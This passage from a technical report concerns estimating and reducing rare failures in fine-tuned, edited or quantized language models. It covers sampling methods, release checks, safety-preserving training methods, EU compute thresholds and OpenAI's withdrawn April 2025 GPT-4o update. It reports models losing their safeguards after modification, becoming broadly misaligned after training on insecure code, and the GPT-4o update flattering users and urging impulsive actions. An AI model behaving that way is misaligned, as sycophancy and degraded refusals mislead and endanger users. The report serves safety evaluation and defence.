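| 4σ | 7,000 times fewer | 8.9 million times as many |

Long shifts are therefore useful only in a direction known to cause the failures. A simple precaution is to draw half the models without any shift and calculate the importance weights for the mixture. No importance weight can then exceed 2, so even a useless direction at most doubles the number of trials needed.

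The direction towards a harmful fine-tuned model would be a poor choice, because random noise practically never moves a model that far in one chosen direction. Sampling around the fine-tuned model would find many failures, but each would have a weight of practically zero. The failures that make up the tail under random noise must lie elsewhere in weight space.

Failures may also lie in many directions. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) considers random noise on the input of an image classifier with just two layers of 20 neurons. Even this small network had a huge number of separate places where failures were most likely. An estimate that shifts its sampling towards only one of them will usually miss the others and come out too low.

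*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) is the closest published work on random weights. It estimates the probability that random weights fall in the region around a trained network where behaviour stays almost the same, not the probability of a rare failure. For a language model with 31 million weights, the estimate was about one in 10^360,000,000. EleutherAI later tried this measure, called the local volume, as a test for misalignment.

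Scherlis and Belrose's simplest estimate of the region's volume is right on average but almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small. In n dimensions, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes 1.01ⁿ times as much volume, so a few directions that a sample almost never includes dominate the average. Sampling flatter directions more often raised the estimate substantially, but Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close it is to the truth. In a small network, the final estimate was almost equal to the largest single sample. Failure probabilities needn't be this extreme, but an estimate almost equal to its largest sample is a warning sign there too.

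### Stages, bit flips and training data

Sequential Monte Carlo may suit noise on the weights better, because it needs no direction in advance. From a noise vector ε that passes the current threshold, one can propose

ε′ = √(1 − β²) × ε + β × (fresh noise),

with β between 0 and 1. The result has the same normal distribution as ε, however many weights there are. A small β keeps most of the old noise and therefore, one hopes, most of the harm.

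For a probability of one in 3,000, as in the Claude example, the staged method would need about 3,700 noised copies. With 80 harmful requests per copy, that is 296,000 answers. Its relative error would be at least 17%, and ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 copies to match that. The harm score should be the model's probability of complying, because counting how many of the 80 requests each copy complies with would produce many ties, which Eshra and colleagues warn can bias the estimate.

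The staged method is less promising for bit flips. A single flipped bit can wreck a model, and a copy with slightly raised perplexity isn't necessarily close to collapse. Importance sampling is more natural here, since the traced collapses suggest which bits to test more often.

In *ISimDL*, Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023) used gradients to choose which bits to flip in two image classifiers, and found damaging faults up to 15 times as often as with uniform sampling. They judged the method by the faults it found and did not estimate a failure probability, which would also require accounting for the bits that seem harmless.

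Suppose that 0.1% of a model's bits look dangerous, and that 20 of 1,000 test flips among them wreck the model. These bits then contribute 0.1% × 2% = 0.002% to the failure rate for a random flip. If another 1,000 flips among the remaining bits cause no failures, the failure rate among those bits could still be 0.3%, which is 150 times the suspicious bits' contribution. Testing the suspicious bits gives a good estimate of their contribution to the risk, but an upper limit for the whole model depends on the other bits.

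A search for the worst case can't replace an estimate, because it doesn't show how likely that case is. It can still test whether a remedy helps in the worst case. Qin and colleagues found that methods which improve average accuracy under weight noise can do surprisingly little for the worst case.

Reweighting also works for training data when the probabilities are known. The company that buys health advice from four suppliers, each with a 1% chance of delivering only wrong answers, could simulate purchases with that chance raised to 25%. Exactly one supplier would then be bad in 42% of the test runs instead of 3.9%, and each of those runs would get a weight of 0.092 to correct for the oversampling. For factual edits, one could oversample prompts that begin with a one-word subject.

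Random seeds are harder to handle because even nearby seeds, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated data orders, so a search can't move gradually towards a bad seed. One could instead take the data order from a bad run and swap a few examples at a time, but each step would require another fine-tuning run, and even a small change in the order may not preserve the failure.

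## What should be checked before a fine-tuned or edited model is released?

A developer who fine-tunes a model ten times usually releases only one of the results, so it may seem enough to test that one and ignore tail risk.

For a single release, thorough tests of the model are better evidence about it than the failure rate of the recipe that produced it. The failure rate still matters when tests can miss damage, when many customers fine-tune the same model, or when software edits a model automatically.

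Suppose a developer's tests catch half of all bad models and never reject a good one. If 5% of a recipe's runs go bad, a model that passes still has a 2.6% chance of being bad. If 0.1% of runs go bad, the chance is 0.05%. Both models have the same test results, so the developer can learn that their risks differ only by checking the runs it didn't ship.

### Ten bad models in ten thousand

Suppose that 10,000 customers each fine-tune their own copy of a model, and that 0.1% of such runs destroy the model's safeguards (an invented rate). Each customer faces a risk of one in 1,000 and may reasonably ignore it, but the company that offers the fine-tuning should expect about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 failures. If the failures are independent, the chance of having none is about one in 22,000, and the chance of having between 4 and 17 is about 97%.

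The company could test every model. If the test catches 90% of bad models and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, it will flag nine of the ten bad models and about 100 good ones. A second test with new prompts would then have to separate them. This is likely cheaper than showing in advance that the failure rate is as low as 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 fine-tuning runs without a failure.

The original ROME program broke GPT-J in one edit out of every 258. At that rate, a service that automatically made 100 separate edits a day would produce a broken model every two or three days.

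### Checks on edits

An editor can check the size (norm) of an update before applying it, with almost no computation. The ROME updates that wrecked GPT-2-XL were about 500 times as large as ordinary ones, so a limit of ten times the usual norm would probably have stopped most of them. But this check can miss harmful updates, because the harm also depends on the update's direction. Anand's 1,000 gentle LoRA edits did far more harm than noise of the same norm.

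Measuring perplexity after each edit also takes little computing time. Yang and colleagues made and tested at least 65,757 edits in 43 days of processor time, an average of less than a minute each. This check would have caught every collapse they found, since they defined a collapse by its perplexity. It can miss other damage, as in Anand's control experiment, where general knowledge collapsed but perplexity rose only modestly. The editor should also ask the model the edited question in plain words, because the corrected ROME program prevents the collapses, but most of the edits that had caused them then have no effect.

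After a series of edits, the model needs a broad test of its abilities. AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5-7B to near chance on MMLU while edit success and locality looked normal. A developer can test the model on 400 questions after every 100 edits and save each copy that passes, then return to the last good copy if a later one fails. For 1,000 edits, this takes 4,000 short answers. Each test has a margin of error of about five points, so it can detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

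A broad test can also miss the loss of a specific ability. The gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but made the model's confident decisions about conflicting evidence less reliable. If the model will work with retrieved documents, the developer should also test it on documents that contradict each other.

### Comparing answers one by one

After fine-tuning or quantization, the developer should give the old and new models the same harmful requests and compare the answers one by one. General scores such as perplexity are a poor substitute because they can miss a loss of safety. In *Aligned but Fragile*, storing the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four bits raised its perplexity only from 8.3 to 9.0, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 10.7% to 21.0%.

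Comparing a model's answers to each request before and after modification can also show whether a small change in the total is real. When Agnihotri and colleagues reduced Qwen3-4B to four bits, the number of unsafe requests it fulfilled rose from 44 to 57 out of 300. They report only the totals, so we don't know how many answers changed in each direction. If 13 changed from refusal to compliance and none changed the other way, chance would produce a split that one-sided about once in 4,000 tests. If 40 changed to compliance and 27 to refusal, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

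The comparison requires answers from both models and a judge to label them. If the answers are sampled randomly, it also requires a second run of the original model, to measure how many answers change even when the weights don't.

The measured success rate of harmful requests can depend on how the answers are judged. In *Aligned but Fragile*, quantizing both the weights and activations of Qwen2-7B to four bits raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 3,232. The measured success rate was 0% with one judge model, 72% with another, and 100% with a search for refusal phrases. A model with that perplexity writes mostly nonsense, so developers should count incoherent answers separately.

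Some of the test prompts should resemble the fine-tuning data in subject and format, because a model may misbehave mainly on such prompts. Bakman and colleagues' models gave bad advice mainly on subjects related to their harmless training data, and models trained partly on insecure code misbehaved mainly under prompts about coding.

### Several seeds for a method

A single run isn't enough to judge a training method. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, three models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with the other. Each extra seed requires another fine-tuning run and another round of tests. Five seeds can show whether a difference between two methods is larger than the usual variation between seeds, but even if none of the five fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

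The last step at which training could safely stop differed between seeds, so a developer should test the saved models from the run it plans to release instead of reusing a stopping step from another run. If it releases the best of several runs, it should test that model again on new prompts, because the best score is partly luck.

### Penalizing movement away from alignment

Developers can also change the training itself. *AsFT* adds a penalty that discourages movement away from the alignment direction d, the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. For an update Δ, the training loss becomes

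task loss + λ × ‖CΔ‖², with C = I − d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ.

The matrix C removes the part of the update that lies along d and keeps the rest. If d = (1, 0) and Δ = (3, 4), then CΔ = (0, 4), and the penalty is 16λ. Movement along d is not penalized because three models tolerated 13 to 67 times as much movement along d as along the direction of harmful fine-tuning before their safety broke down.

The table gives results for four models that learned to sort news articles from 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful.

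| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe answers, AsFT | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% | 15.2% | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.2% | 5.2% | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.0% | 6.0% | 88.3% | 86.6% |

Safety improved greatly, but Qwen and Gemma each lost about two points of accuracy. Accuracy also fell when λ was above 10. When the data contained no harmful examples, unsafe answers from Llama-2 were already rare and fell only from 2.4% to 1.6%.

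The method needs the base model's weights. When they aren't available, a variant uses harmful examples to find a direction to avoid. Averaged over five dataset sizes, 14.8% of answers were unsafe with ordinary fine-tuning, 9.0% with the variant and 3.2% with the full method.

It's less clear that the alignment direction is responsible. The cosine between d and harmful updates averaged about 0.0006, so if the penalty treats the weights as one long vector, it exempts only about 0.00004% of such an update's squared norm. The penalty is then almost the same as λ × ‖Δ‖², which keeps updates short. In a control experiment, penalizing only movement along d left the models unsafe, but a penalty on such a small part of the update could hardly have had any effect. A better control would penalize the length of the whole update. The closest comparison in *AsFT* is Lisa, a method that also limits how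 far the weights drift. Lisa left 16.8% of Llama-2's answers unsafe, but it differs from AsFT in other ways too.

### Training on disturbed copies

*Aligned but Fragile* uses zeroth-order optimization, which estimates a gradient from losses alone. It draws a random direction v, measures the loss f a short distance β to either side of the current weights, and computes

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v.

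If β is 0.001 and the two losses are 2.003 and 2.001, the factor in front of v is 1, so the next step moves the weights in the direction opposite to v. The average of g over many random directions is the gradient of E[f(θ + βv)], the mean loss of slightly perturbed models. Using g to reduce this loss should therefore lead to weights that remain safe after small changes.

These estimates are noisy, so the method uses them only for a short final stage.

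1. Train the model for 100 ordinary steps on safety examples.
2. Disturb one layer at a time, first with noise and then with quantization, and rank the layers by how much the loss on safety examples rises.
3. Take ten zeroth-order steps that change only the most sensitive layers, four in the case of Llama-3-8B.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3-8B, including a version that applied the last stage to all layers.

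| Disturbance | Original model | After 100 ordinary steps | After ten more steps, all layers | After ten more steps, sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Strong weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary safety training. The zeroth-order steps add a little more, but neither version of them helped against every disturbance. The differences are also small. The scores without noise are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that the test used 300 requests, so the fall from 9.0% to 6.7% would be seven answers. When answers were scored by searching for refusal phrases, the steps on sensitive layers made the model slightly worse under weight noise (from 14.7% to 15.6%).

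The last stage added 152 seconds to 1,147 seconds of ordinary training and needed about a third of the memory. It hardly affected perplexity, which the ordinary safety training had already raised from 8.3 to 9.4.

### A lower mean or a smaller tail?

Neither paper shows that its defence reduces tail risk. *AsFT* reports one average score for each setting and no spread across seeds. With its defence, the highest rate of unsafe answers from Llama-2 across five proportions of harmful data fell from 46.8% to 6.8%. But these are five datasets chosen by the researchers, and a rare bad run on any of them would probably have gone unnoticed.

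The mathematical result in *Aligned but Fragile* is explicitly about a mean. It defines the robustness gap as

R(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ),

the average rise in loss under noise of size ρ. If ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, one sufficiently small zeroth-order step lowers the expected gap. That could happen without any change in the tail. Suppose the loss rises by 1 in 99 of 100 noisy copies and by 100 in the last. Halving the rise in the 99 reduces the mean from 1.99 to 1.50 and leaves the worst copy as it was.

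The experiments can't fill this gap. Many of the scores under noise are multiples of 1/900, which suggests each is an average over three draws of noise. Liu and Chen's rotation, by contrast, was tested 1,000 times per model, and the failures were counted. To test AsFT in the same way, one could follow the protocol described earlier and fine-tune a model 300 times with the penalty and 300 times without, using the same seeds and data samples for both.

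### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

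The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it. It released the model because it gave more weight to the favourable test and trial results than to the expert testers' impressions.

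The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI changed the training deliberately, and its tests didn't measure the sycophancy that resulted. There is no sign that an unlucky seed was to blame, and training the same update with ten seeds might have produced ten sycophantic models with good scores. The case also shows why testing changes separately isn't enough, since the problem seems to have come from their combination.

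OpenAI has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It has also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user metrics look good.

### When does a modified model create new duties in the EU?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, must also evaluate these models and reduce those risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

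Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is the use of more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

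The threshold applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model, though the provider's existing duties continue. An update like the one to GPT-4o would therefore count as a change to the existing model.

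Few fine-tuning runs come near the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training data, so full fine-tuning of the same model crosses the threshold only if it processes more than about a third as much data as the original training. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, a company fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would need more than a million passes through them. Yet about 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and making a single factual edit or a 4-bit copy takes even less compute.

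The threshold is therefore a very poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission intends most fine-tuning to fall below it, so that developers can build on existing models without a heavy burden. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission notes that its approach may change as the technology and the market develop.

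There is still a good case for a simple compute threshold, because a company can work out its compute before it starts training and gets the same answer every time. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson makes this argument for the related threshold that decides whether a model counts as general-purpose. A rule based on behaviour would require an agreed test, and the result could depend on the judge, the prompts or the random seed. Two companies using the same recipe and data might then get different results, so that only one became a provider. Several of the duties also concern documentation and copyright, and the amount of training data is a sensible guide for those.

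The threshold works less well for systemic risk. The Commission justifies the extra duties for large modifications by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. That reasoning seems to assume that the provider can foresee the effects of small modifications, but before 2025 few people would have predicted that training on insecure code would make a model malicious in general conversation. If customers who make small modifications have no duty to test for such effects, only the original provider has a duty to assess systemic risk. It is also best placed to fine-tune its model a few hundred times and count the failures.
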